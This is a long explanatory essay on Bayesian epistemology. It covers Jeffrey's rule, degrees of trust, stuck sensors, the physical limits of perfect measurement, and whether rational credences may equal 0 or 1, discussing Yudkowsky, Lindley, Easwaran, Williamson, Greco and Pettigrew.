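Jeffrey's wider view, radical probabilism, is that rational learning need not make an agent certain of anything. A critic might reply that you can be unsure of a chair's colour but still certain of the experience of looking at it. Jeffrey's defenders answer that the retina and optic nerve process and distort the signal, and later stages of the brain add noise, so there is no clear point at which an uncertain signal becomes a certain observation. The critic can then say that updating must start somewhere, and whatever arrives at that point is the evidence. For example, an engineer who distrusts a camera can still design a system to be certain of which message it received from the camera.

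Lewis thought that he and Jeffrey were considering different cases. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis says that conditionalisation is meant for an idealised subject "who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence", and accepts that Jeffrey's advice suits fallible subjects.

A theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell brings the two positions closer. When there are finitely many possibilities, a change in an agent's credences could have come from conditionalising on some event in a richer space if and only if no possibility rises from probability zero. For the chair, we can invent an event that always occurs if the chair is brown and occurs with probability 3/7 if it is black. Conditionalising on this event raises a credence of 0.5 in "brown" to 0.7. You may be unable to put the event into words, but an ideal counterpart who could identify it would reach the same credences by becoming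 certain of it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar construction for an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor. The agent applies Jeffrey's rule to hypotheses about the temperature without becoming certain of any of them. It calculates the new credences using additional "imaginary" propositions, and each state of the sensor makes it certain of one of these.

The critic's position is consistent, but the certain evidence is then about the agent's own input instead of the chair. If every possible input has a positive probability under both hypotheses, the finite-evidence result still applies to the chair's colour. Jeffrey's approach is more natural for people, who often can't say what changed their minds.

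### Trust in incoming information

The amount of trust an agent places in a report is different from how probable the agent thinks the reported proposition is. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, develops a theory of this kind of trust. Let s be the degree of trust, from 0 for ignoring the report to 1 for accepting it completely. An agent that goes a fraction s of the way to complete acceptance, and then a fraction s′ of what remains, has gone s + s′ − ss′ of the way in total. The quantity

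t = −(1/β) ln(1−s)

turns this combination into addition, where β is a positive number that sets the unit. With β = 1, a trust of 0.9 corresponds to t = 2.3, a trust of 0.99 to t = 4.6, and full trust to t = ∞.

The additive scale is useful because independent reports of equal strength add equal amounts. Full trust is infinite on this scale, so no finite number of partly trusted reports can have the same effect as one that the agent trusts fully. The infinite value doesn't by itself make full trust unreachable, since s = 1 describes the same state.

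How much partial trust changes a credence depends on the update rule. The simplest rule moves the credence a fraction s of the way from p to 1. A rule based on the work of Glenn Shafer multiplies the odds by 1/(1−s). With s = 0.9, the first rule raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.95, and the second raises it to 0.91. For Shafer's rule with β = 1, t is the log likelihood ratio.

Richardson shows that both rules follow the path of steepest ascent under the Fisher metric, the first for ln p and the second for p itself. On the Bernoulli line, this means that

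dp/dt = 1−p for the first rule, and dp/dt = p(1−p) for the second.

Under the second rule, log-odds rise at a constant rate. Under both rules, the credence approaches 1 but never reaches it at finite t, even though the Fisher length of the path is finite.

Richardson also points out that updates with full trust are irreversible. After conditionalising on E, an agent can't work out its old credences from its new ones and E alone. An update with a finite, positive likelihood ratio is reversible, because dividing the new odds by the ratio gives the old odds. By this standard Jeffrey's rule is also a full-trust update, even if q is only 0.7, because the agent accepts q without question and discards its old credence in A.

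### A sensor that may be stuck

An agent may fail to get close to certainty even with unlimited evidence. Suppose a sensor reports whether H is true and is wrong 1% of the time, but there is a probability of 1/1,000 that it is stuck and always reports "yes". After n readings that all say "yes", the likelihood ratio in favour of H is

(0.999 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.01ⁿ + 0.001).

| Consecutive "yes" readings | Likelihood ratio for H | If the sensor could not be stuck |
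|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 |
| 2 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 969 | 970,299 |
| 10 | 904 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 367 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 10¹,⁹⁹⁶ |

The ratio peaks at 969 after three readings and then falls. Even if H is true, a working sensor should return "no" about once in a hundred readings, so a very long run of "yes" suggests that the sensor is stuck and the readings carry no information about H.

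A single "no" removes this limit because it proves that the sensor is not stuck. Nine "yes" readings and one "no" have a likelihood ratio of 99⁸, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, compared with 904 for ten "yes" readings. The limit would be permanent if a faulty sensor instead said "yes" 99% of the time whether or not H was true. Its output would then look just like that of a working sensor when H is true, so the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1,000.

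Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analyse this effect in *Too good to be true* (2016). One of their examples is an identity parade in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of parades are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, when three witnesses all pick the suspect. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

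Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges voted unanimously to convict. They also apply the analysis to repeated tests of whether a number is prime, which are important in cryptography. When they allow for hardware errors, they find that some standard analyses underestimate the rate of wrong answers by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

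### A state that may change

Old evidence loses value if the state of the world can change. Suppose H says that a machine is currently running, and at each step there is a probability δ, less than 1/2, that the machine switches from running to stopped or the reverse. If the agent's credence after one reading is p, its credence just before the next is

(1−δ)p + δ(1−p) = δ + (1−2δ)p.

The credence before each reading is never below δ or above 1−δ, even if the agent was certain a moment earlier. With δ = 0.01, it stays between 0.01 and 0.99, and its log-odds stay between −4.6 and 4.6. A reading with a likelihood ratio of 99 can raise the credence to at most 0.9999, but the next step brings it back to 0.99 or less.

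*Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* gives the same calculation in log-odds, using a formula that levels off at ±ln((1−δ)/δ). *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives a model of this kind and reports that people's decisions in two tasks were consistent with it. When a belief is strong, further evidence for it adds little, because an old observation may describe a state that has since ended.

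### Certainty in the limit

An agent's credence can approach 1 without ever reaching it. By Lévy's zero-one law, the agent's credence in H tends, as evidence accumulates, to the credence the agent would have if it knew the whole infinite sequence of evidence. If that sequence would settle whether H is true, the credence tends to 1 when H is true and to 0 when H is false. This convergence has probability 1 under the agent's own initial probabilities.

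The law of large numbers gives this result directly for the coin whose chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. If the chance is 0.6, the log-odds after n tosses are close to 0.081n when n is large, so they grow without limit. After 1,000 tosses they are typically around 81, which leaves a credence of about 10⁻³⁵ in the false hypothesis.

The law does not guarantee convergence to certainty if the evidence leaves H unsettled. An agent with the possibly stuck sensor is 99.9% sure that the sensor works and that its credence will therefore approach the truth. If the sensor is stuck, the endless run of "yes" returns the agent to its original credence. Evidence can also weaken too quickly for the agent to approach certainty. If observations add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on to the log-odds, the total never exceeds 2, and an agent who started with even odds never exceeds a credence of about 0.88.

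The agent also has to start with some credence in the truth. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.6 and 0.4 as possible probabilities of heads. The lead of heads over tails is then a random walk, which reaches every whole number infinitely often. The agent's credence in 0.6 will therefore rise above 0.9999 and fall below 0.0001 infinitely often. This doesn't contradict the law, because the agent gave probability zero to the coin being fair.

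### The physical cost of a perfect measurement

Physics gives a reason to think that measurements always have finite likelihood ratios. In *Ideal Projective Measurements Have Infinite Resource Costs* (2018), Guryanova, Friis and Huber consider a quantum system and a "pointer", the part of the measuring device that records the result. After an ideal measurement, reading the pointer reveals the system's state with probability 1.

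Guryanova and colleagues prove that a perfect measurement requires a pointer that starts with probability exactly zero of being in some of its possible states. A pointer at any temperature above absolute zero has a nonzero probability of being in each of them. By the third law of thermodynamics, no finite amount of time, energy and control can remove that probability completely, so a perfect measurement needs infinite resources.

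Their formula is especially simple for a pointer with two energy levels that measures a system with two states. If the levels differ by an energy E, the temperature is T and k is Boltzmann's constant, the highest possible probability of a correct reading is

1/(1 + e^(−E/kT)).

The log-odds of a correct reading are therefore E/kT. A 1% error rate requires an energy difference of at least 4.6kT, and each further tenfold reduction in error requires about 2.3kT more. Larger pointers can reduce the error, but no finite pointer in thermal equilibrium can eliminate it, because that would require an infinite energy difference or a temperature of absolute zero. *Universal tradeoff relations between resource cost and irreversibility of channels* (2025) similarly proves that a measurement able to distinguish certain pairs of quantum states with probability 1 needs an infinite amount of a thermodynamic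 resource, namely disequilibrium with the surroundings.

These results concern the correlation between a system and a record of it. They support the assumption, needed for the finite-evidence result, that a reading can occur under either hypothesis. An agent can still have a credence of 1, by trusting an imperfect device completely or by conditionalising on the record itself. Guryanova and colleagues also leave aside how a measurement comes to have one definite result. The argument depends on quantum theory and the third law, which an agent might believe with a credence below 1.

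### Losing certainty

If an agent's credence in H is 1, its credence in "not-H and E" is 0 for every E. So P(H|E) = 1 whenever P(E) is above 0, and ordinary conditionalisation can never lower the credence in H. Conditionalisation also makes an agent certain of its evidence, so it can never correct a mistake about that evidence.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla illustrates the problem with a patient who misreads a medical report. Suppose that 2.5% of people like the patient have a disease, and that the test is positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The patient reads the result as positive, conditionalises, and has a credence of 0.33 in having the disease. On a second reading, the patient sees that the result was negative. The credence should fall to about 0.0013, but conditionalising on a positive result has set the probability of a negative one to zero. The usual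 formula for the credence in disease given a negative result, P(disease and negative)/P(negative), is therefore 0/0. Jeffrey's rule doesn't help, because it uses the same conditional credence.

Rescorla proposes to conditionalise on the event of probability zero, using Kolmogorov's general theory of conditional probability. This theory defines conditional probabilities for a whole family of possible observations together, instead of defining each one by division. Averaged over the family, the conditional probabilities must equal the unconditional ones.

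Statisticians already use the theory for continuous quantities. An agent who spreads credence evenly over all temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees gives probability zero to each exact value, and so has a credence of 1 that the temperature is not exactly 37 degrees. If the agent then learns that the temperature is exactly 37 degrees, that credence falls to 0. An agent can therefore have a credence of 1 in something and still accept evidence against it.

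The drawback is that an agent's ordinary credences no longer determine its conditional ones. After the misreading, a negative result has zero weight in Kolmogorov's average, so the theory would allow the patient any credence in the disease given a negative result, including 0.9999. Rescorla therefore adds a norm called Rigidity. If an agent's credences change only because it has become certain of a particular result, it should keep its old credences conditional on each possible result. The patient then keeps the value 0.0013 from before the misreading, and uses it when the mistake is discovered.

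The least-change account of conditionalisation does not extend to this update. When P(E) = 0, −ln P(E) is infinite, and so is the KL divergence from the old credences to any new ones that make E certain. No change is smallest, so Rigidity has to determine the new credences in place of minimising KL divergence. The patient also could not have made this change by conditionalising on an event of positive probability in a richer space, because that cannot raise the probability of the negative result from zero.

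Rescorla acknowledges that the proposal doesn't cover every case. A scientist may become certain of a measurement that an assistant reports and then learn that the assistant is a habitual liar. If the reported value is correct, both things the scientist learned are true, and Rigidity gives no guidance. Brian Skyrms suggested that an agent could keep a record of its original credences and its evidence, delete the doubtful item and update again on the rest. This method gives sensible credences once the agent has decided what to delete, but it doesn't explain how to decide.

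Under Rescorla's proposal, evidence with a positive probability still can't remove certainty, however improbable the evidence is. Timothy Williamson imagines someone who puts a red ball and a black ball into a bag, then draws a ball and replaces it 10,000 times, and gets red every time. He thinks the person should stop being certain that a black ball went in. Rescorla replies that the person may doubt whether the black ball is still there, but should remain certain of having put it in, because improbable events happen.

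Rescorla's answer follows from a credence of exactly 1, but it is a good reason to doubt that the person should have had that credence. If the person had started with a credence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, and the only alternative had been that both balls were red, about thirty red draws would have reduced it to one half.

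## Whether a rational agent may assign probability 0 or 1

An agent that updates by ordinary conditionalisation can never lower a credence of 1. Yudkowsky argues that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. Lewis and many other philosophers defend a milder norm, regularity, which allows probability 0 only for what is impossible and probability 1 only for what is necessary.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

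1. Probabilities, odds and log-odds are interchangeable, so none is a more legitimate measure of uncertainty than the rest.
2. In log-odds, a probability of 0 becomes minus infinity and a probability of 1 becomes plus infinity.
3. The log-odds distance between two credences is the evidence needed to go from one to the other, so certainty requires infinitely strong evidence.
4. Infinity is not a real number, and ordinary arithmetic fails for it. Bayes' theorem fails in a similar way when an agent observes something to which it gave probability 0.
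5. We should therefore say that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as plus and minus infinity are not real numbers.

Yudkowsky supports the claim of equal legitimacy with Cox's theorem, by which any numerical representation of uncertainty that meets certain plausible conditions is equivalent to probability. But this equivalence does not favor log-odds over probability, and each scale is convenient for different tasks. Suppose a bell has a 20% chance of ringing if a die shows 1 and a 10% chance otherwise. When it rings, the odds on a 1 double from 1:5 to 2:5. Odds are less convenient for finding the chance of rolling 4 or less. The four probabilities of 1/6 add up to 4/6, but adding the four odds of 1:5 gives 4:5 instead of the correct 2:1.

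The log-odds scale matches each probability strictly between 0 and 1 with exactly one real number. Adding the points −∞ and +∞ to the scale extends the match to 0 and 1. Both correspondences are exact, so anyone who uses the first to prove that 0 and 1 are not probabilities has already assumed that they aren't.

One critic compares log-odds with the logarithm of speed. Distance equals speed times time, so the logarithm of distance is the logarithm of speed plus the logarithm of time. A parked car has a speed of zero, which has no finite logarithm, but the original formula still correctly gives a distance of zero for any length of time.

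Yudkowsky's claim about evidence is correct if every observation has a finite likelihood ratio, but it limits how an agent can become certain, not which credences exist. Special relativity has an exact parallel. A spaceship moving at a fraction v of the speed of light has rapidity ½ ln((1+v)/(1−v)), and successive boosts in the same direction add to its rapidity. Setting v = 2p − 1 makes the rapidity equal to half the log-odds of p, so boosts combine as pieces of evidence do. No finite series of boosts can bring the spaceship to the speed of light, where rapidity is infinite, but light travels at that speed.

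The failure of Bayes' theorem when the evidence has probability 0 is not always a defect either. For example, there is no correct probability that a die roll is greater than 3 given that it is both odd and even, because no number is both.

### The sure event

Probability theory needs the number 1 because the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to it. The log-odds scale also relies on this, since the odds on H are p/(1−p) only because H and not-H together have probability 1.

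Yudkowsky replies that no real list of possibilities is complete. A die could land on its edge, or a meteor could hit it. We could add a symbol for everything we haven't considered, but we would be assigning infinite certainty to the enlarged list, and Yudkowsky would prefer a theory without such special symbols. He accepts that such a theory would require rederiving many standard theorems.

The meteor is a good reason not to assign probability 1 to "the die will show a number from 1 to 6", but it gives us no reason to doubt "the die will show a number from 1 to 6 or it won't". One reader of Yudkowsky's essay sketched a probability theory based on a logic with no guaranteed truths, so such a theory may be feasible, but we don't need it to warn people against overconfidence.

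Yudkowsky later described a more modest aim, which was to ask whether we could do without the special cases of 0 and 1 if nothing else were lost. He said the practical question for people is whether it makes sense to declare themselves infinitely certain.

### Cromwell's rule

A narrower claim is that no one should give an empirical proposition a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* defends this claim and notes that some people would extend it to logical facts. Unlike Yudkowsky's conclusion, the narrower claim leaves the mathematics of probability unchanged. An agent can still have credence 0.7 that it will rain and credence 1 that it either will or won't.

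Statisticians call this norm Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who once urged the Scottish church to consider that it might be wrong. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* gives the version in a book by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which makes an exception for anything that logic can prove or refute.

Lindley's best-known example, which Statistics How To quotes, is the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. He recommends giving it a small probability, such as one in a million, so that astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could change your mind. Three independent samples, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, would raise that probability to 0.999. A probability of 0 would stay at 0 however many samples the astronauts brought back.

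Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, calls zero probabilities "in a sense, unreasonable". But Lindley also makes every probability conditional on H, the quantities the scientist already knows, and gives H probability 1. The objection to zero probabilities therefore applies to opinions about what is still unknown, and doesn't settle whether anyone can know an observation for certain.

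Lewis similarly requires regularity only of an agent's initial credences, before conditionalisation makes the agent certain of any evidence. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, finds this restriction hard to justify. An agent can foresee that it might become certain of something false, so it is unclear why it should stop allowing for that possibility once it has become certain.

### Bets that can only lose

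The betting argument for regularity strengthens the requirement that credences be coherent. An agent's credences are coherent if no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss. They are strictly coherent if no such set of bets makes a loss possible and a gain impossible. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny studied this stricter condition in the mid-1950s, and *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* describes its later development.

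A credence of 1 in anything that could be false violates strict coherence. An agent who is certain that a bridge will survive the winter considers $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it survives. After buying the ticket at that price, the agent breaks even if the bridge survives and loses $1 if it collapses.

With finitely many possibilities, coherent credences are strictly coherent exactly when every possibility has positive credence. Any set of bets at fair prices has an expected gain of zero, so if a possibility with positive credence brings a loss, some other possibility must bring a gain.

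Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that an agent need not accept a bet whose price exactly matches its credence. If we assume only that the agent accepts bets at better prices, the ordinary argument for coherence still works. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay $0.59 for a $1 ticket on each, and is sure to lose $0.18. The argument for strict coherence fails, because a ticket on the bridge must now cost less than $1, so the agent makes a profit if the bridge survives. The agent can refuse the ticket at exactly $1, since its expected gain is zero and it could lose money but not make any.

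In a more dramatic bet from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, an agent with credence 1 in a proposition should apparently accept a penny in exchange for agreeing to be tortured if the proposition is false. Easwaran responds that the same reasoning would also rule out credences slightly below 1. Someone who maximises expected money will risk $1 million to gain one cent at any credence above about 0.99999999. The example is therefore at least as much a problem for maximising expected value as for certainty.

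### The charge of stubbornness

Lewis also argues that an agent who starts with credence 0 in something possible would refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. If P(A) = 0, then P(A|B) = 0 for any evidence B with positive probability.

Easwaran answers with a dilemma. If an agent can learn some B to which it gave credence 0, then theories that define conditional probabilities without dividing by P(B) allow B to raise its credence in A above 0. If the agent can never learn such a B, then nothing it could observe would support A, so it isn't stubborn to keep a credence of 0.

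The dilemma is convincing for the proposition that a rod is exactly √2 metres long, since no instrument could confirm it. It is less convincing for the cheese hypothesis, because a hoaxer could also produce samples of cheese. The samples therefore have a positive probability even for someone who gives the hypothesis credence 0. That person would conclude there had been a hoax however many samples arrived, so Lindley's complaint would still apply.

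Easwaran also discusses a way for an agent to have a credence of 1 and still recover from surprises. The agent has an ordered list of probability functions and uses the first. If it observes something to which that function gives probability 0, it discards the function, updates the next one on the observation, and uses that instead.

Suppose an agent's first function assigns credence 1 to all swans being white, and its second assigns 1/2 to one swan in ten being black and 1/2 to one in a hundred being black. After seeing a black swan, the agent switches to the second function and has credence 10/11, or about 0.91, that one swan in ten is black. Its earlier certainty was reversible, but only by an observation to which the first function assigned probability 0.

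### More possibilities than positive numbers

Real-valued probabilities cannot satisfy regularity when there are uncountably many possibilities, meaning too many to put in a numbered list. Easwaran's example is a dart thrown at a board. Suppose the board is square and the dart is equally likely to land in any two regions of equal area. A vertical strip 1/n as wide as the board has probability 1/n. The line down the centre lies inside such a strip for every n, so its probability is less than every positive real number. If that probability is a real number, it must be 0, even though the centre of the dart could land exactly on the line.

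Some positions on the board must have credence 0 even if the credences are unequal. At most n exclusive possibilities can each have a credence of 1/n or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive credence is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so we could list all the possibilities with positive credence by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But no list, even an infinite one, contains every position on the board.

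An agent can give every possibility in a countably infinite set a positive credence, but cannot give them all the same positive credence. In a lottery over all the whole numbers, an agent could give the tickets credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the lottery is fair, however, these differences are unjustified, and any equal positive credence would make the total greater than 1.

The problem also affects empirical claims, as with the agent who had credence 1 that the temperature was not exactly 37 degrees. We can avoid this objection by applying Cromwell's rule only to propositions that measurements of finite precision could support. A measurement to ten decimal places picks out an interval, which can have positive credence.

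In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek proves that every probability assignment gives uncountably many genuine possibilities a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or gives them no probability at all.

Easwaran argues that an agent can assign credence 0 both to the dart hitting the line and to a contradiction, yet be more confident that the dart will hit the line. On this account, an agent can be more confident in one proposition than another if it has a higher credence in the first, or if the first is true in every case where the second is true and in some further cases. Hitting the line meets the second condition because it happens in some cases and a contradiction is never true.

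Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, agrees that proposals of this kind rank possible events above impossible ones, but gives a counterexample to them. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, adds that real-valued credences and such a rule are inconsistent with two assumptions about comparative confidence. One is that two particular rankings of the events in a lottery over the whole numbers can each be rational.

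### Infinitesimal credences

Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number, to preserve regularity. In the 1960s, the mathematician Abraham Robinson constructed number systems called hyperreals, which contain infinitesimals and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. An agent could then give each position of the dart an infinitesimal credence instead of 0.

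If infinitesimal probabilities are allowed, an infinite log-odds distance from 1/2 no longer implies certainty. For a positive infinitesimal ε, a credence of 1−ε is below 1, but its log-odds are larger than any real number. Its Fisher-Rao distance from certainty, about 2√ε, is infinitesimal.

An agent with an infinitesimal credence that the moon is made of green cheese would be no easier to persuade than one with credence 0. As Easwaran points out, if A has an infinitesimal credence and the evidence B has an ordinary positive probability, then P(A|B) is at most P(A)/P(B), which is still infinitesimal.

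### An infinite run of heads

Williamson argues in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007) that infinitesimals can't save regularity. In Easwaran's presentation of the argument, two fair coins are tossed once a second for ever. The first coin starts at second 1 and the second coin at second 2. Consider three events:

- A₁: the first coin always lands heads.
- A₂: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
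- B₁: the second coin always lands heads.

A₁ and B₁ each describe an endless run of heads by a fair coin, and it shouldn't matter when the run starts, so P(A₁) = P(B₁). B₁ and A₂ describe runs of heads at the same times, so P(B₁) = P(A₂). But A₁ requires one more head than A₂, and that toss is independent of the others, so P(A₁) = ½ P(A₂). Combining the equations gives P(A₁) = ½ P(A₁), so P(A₁) = 0. The same algebra holds for hyperreals, so P(A₁) can't be infinitesimal either.

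A defender of regularity has to reject one of the first two equations. Williamson's argument requires two of the events to have the same structure, and Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson’s coin-tossing argument*, denies that they do. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, concludes that a corrected version of the argument instead refutes the principle that moving a sequence of independent tosses in time leaves its probability unchanged. This principle holds in the standard theory, but with hyperreal probabilities it fails and regularity survives.

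This reply makes probabilities depend on time or place in ways that seem arbitrary. An example is the infinite set of points on a fair spinner at angles of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on radians from the top. No two of these points coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the set by one radian moves each point to the position of the next, so the rotated set contains every original point except the one at the top. If every point has positive probability, the rotated set must be less probable than the original, although the spinner favours no direction.

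*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* concludes that laws of physics that are the same at all places and times cannot determine regular chances. A defender of regularity might accept an infinitesimal difference, since no experiment could detect it. But an agent would then have to treat some directions as more probable than others without evidence.

Another of Easwaran's objections applies only to Robinson's hyperreals. Suppose an agent's credences depend on the physical state of the world, and real numbers can describe that state. Hyperreal credences would then require a function from real numbers to hyperreals. We can't prove from the usual axioms of set theory that a function with infinitesimal values exists unless we add the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran considers it implausible that the link between brains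 and credences is so complex, and concludes that no physical agent has such credences in ordinary propositions.

This argument would fail if physical quantities could be infinitesimal. It also leaves open whether another system of infinitesimals might work. Hájek makes the related complaint that we have no way to specify which infinitesimal an agent's credence is.

According to Greco, Hájek also objects that regularity, which requires positive credence in every possibility, prevents agents from using expected value to make decisions. Any action, even getting out of bed, could lead to a gamble with infinite expected value. Under regularity, every action then has an infinite or undefined expected value, so an agent can't choose between actions by comparing these values. An agent could avoid this problem by placing an upper limit on how good any outcome can be, but that is a substantial claim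 about value that open-mindedness alone doesn't support.

### Evidence, context and credence 1

Some philosophers hold that rational agents often have credence 1 in ordinary empirical propositions. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows. On this view, the probability of a hypothesis is its probability conditional on everything the person knows, so anything known has probability 1. If you know that you put a black ball into a bag, the probability that you did is 1.

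This certainty is not permanent, because a person can lose knowledge. To find the new probabilities, Williamson returns to the initial ones and conditionalises them on whatever the person still knows. After 10,000 red draws, you might no longer know that a black ball went into the bag, and the probability that it did would then fall below 1. Ordinary conditionalisation can't lower a probability from 1. But Williamson's view makes probabilities depend on knowledge, and people can't always tell whether they know something or only seem to know it.

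Roger Clarke holds that believing a proposition means having credence 1 in it, relative to the possibilities one takes seriously at the time. While planning a trip, you may have credence 1 that your car is outside. If someone then offers you a bet on it at a million to one, you start to take theft seriously, and your credence falls below 1. Your response to such a high-stakes bet therefore doesn't reveal the credence you had before the offer.

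Greco reaches a similar view from the limits of human reasoning. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, so an agent that had to give positive credence to every coherent hypothesis would need to track far more possibilities than it could handle. George Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems.

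Greco suggests that people first choose a small model of their situation and then use probabilities within it. A poker player considers which of the 52 standard cards an opponent might hold, but not a "countess of clovers". The possibilities in the model have total probability 1, so everything outside it has probability 0.

One could instead reserve, say, 1% for "something else". But it is unclear how likely any observation would be if something else were true, or what an action would then achieve. Greco also points out that the rest of the model would still contain certainties. For example, a table of outcomes might treat calling a bet with the better hand as certain to win the money, although an angry opponent could shoot the winner.

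Greco considers a player open-minded if they would replace the model when a strange card appeared. Even a player who had reserved 1% for "something else" would have to do this, because they could not tell from that which card to expect next. The proposal's main weakness, as Greco admits, is that nobody has a good account of how to choose a model or when to abandon it. Without one, an agent could protect a favourite assumption by never reconsidering it.

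### Logical truths

Cromwell's rule exempts logical truths, and the axioms of probability require an agent to be certain of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how a lower credence can lead to a sure loss. If your credence in a logical truth is 0.99 and you sell, for $0.99, a ticket that pays $1 if it is true, you are bound to lose a cent.

The philosopher David Christensen argues that certainty can be unreasonable even here. In a passage that Greco quotes, Christensen imagines never having made a mistake in balancing a chequebook or in any other proof. This record wouldn't show that mistakes are impossible, and as long as they are possible, it seems irrational to be certain that he hasn't made one.

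Suppose that one in a thousand of your checked proofs contains an error that makes the conclusion false. If you have credence 1 in each of a thousand such conclusions, you expect no errors, although you should expect one at that error rate. You would also receive an infinite penalty under the log score if even one conclusion were false. A credence of 0.999 in each conclusion fits your record better, but it is incoherent for every conclusion that is a logical truth. Someone with perfect logical knowledge could identify bets on which you would lose money.

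The Encyclopedia makes a similar point about a person who has no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth. The person might do better in a bet by guessing 0 or 1, but a credence of about one half seems to reflect their evidence better. No mechanical procedure can determine in general whether a sentence is a logical truth, so an agent has no rule it could always follow to become certain of the right sentences.

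Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on a 1967 idea of Ian Hacking's to change the requirements of rationality so that they permit logical uncertainty. Under the betting argument, it is irrational to accept a set of bets that loses in every possible world, so the conclusion depends on which worlds we count. Pettigrew counts every world that the agent has not yet ruled out through observation, reasoning or other thinking, even if it is logically impossible.

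In one of Pettigrew's examples, C is the sentence "A or B", but the agent hasn't yet examined its structure. All eight combinations of truth and falsehood for A, B and C are then open, and any three credences are permissible. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. The permitted credences in C narrow as the agent learns more:

| What the agent has learned | Open combinations | Permitted credence in C |
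|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| A and B can't both be true | 3 | 0.8 |

By the same rule, a student working through a truth table can be unsure of a complicated logical truth. Once the student has ruled out every world in which it is false, their credence in it must be 1. Pettigrew still holds that an ideal agent with no limits on computation or memory must be certain of every logical truth.

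This explains why ignorance of logic need not be irrational, but it doesn't fully answer Christensen. Pettigrew treats successful reasoning as ruling out worlds completely, much as conditionalisation treats an observation as certain. Christensen worries that the reasoning itself may have gone wrong. We could say that fallible reasoning never completely rules out a world, but then someone who had checked a proof many times would still not have to be certain of its conclusion.

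Pettigrew's theory also shows how much of Yudkowsky's aim is compatible with ordinary mathematics. Coherent credences are weighted averages of truth values across the open worlds, with weights that add up to 1. But the agent need not consider any sentence that is true in all of those worlds. For instance, when all eight combinations of truth values for A, B and C are open, none of the three sentences is true in every open world. An agent can therefore have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in everything it considers, while the theory that describes it still uses probability 1.
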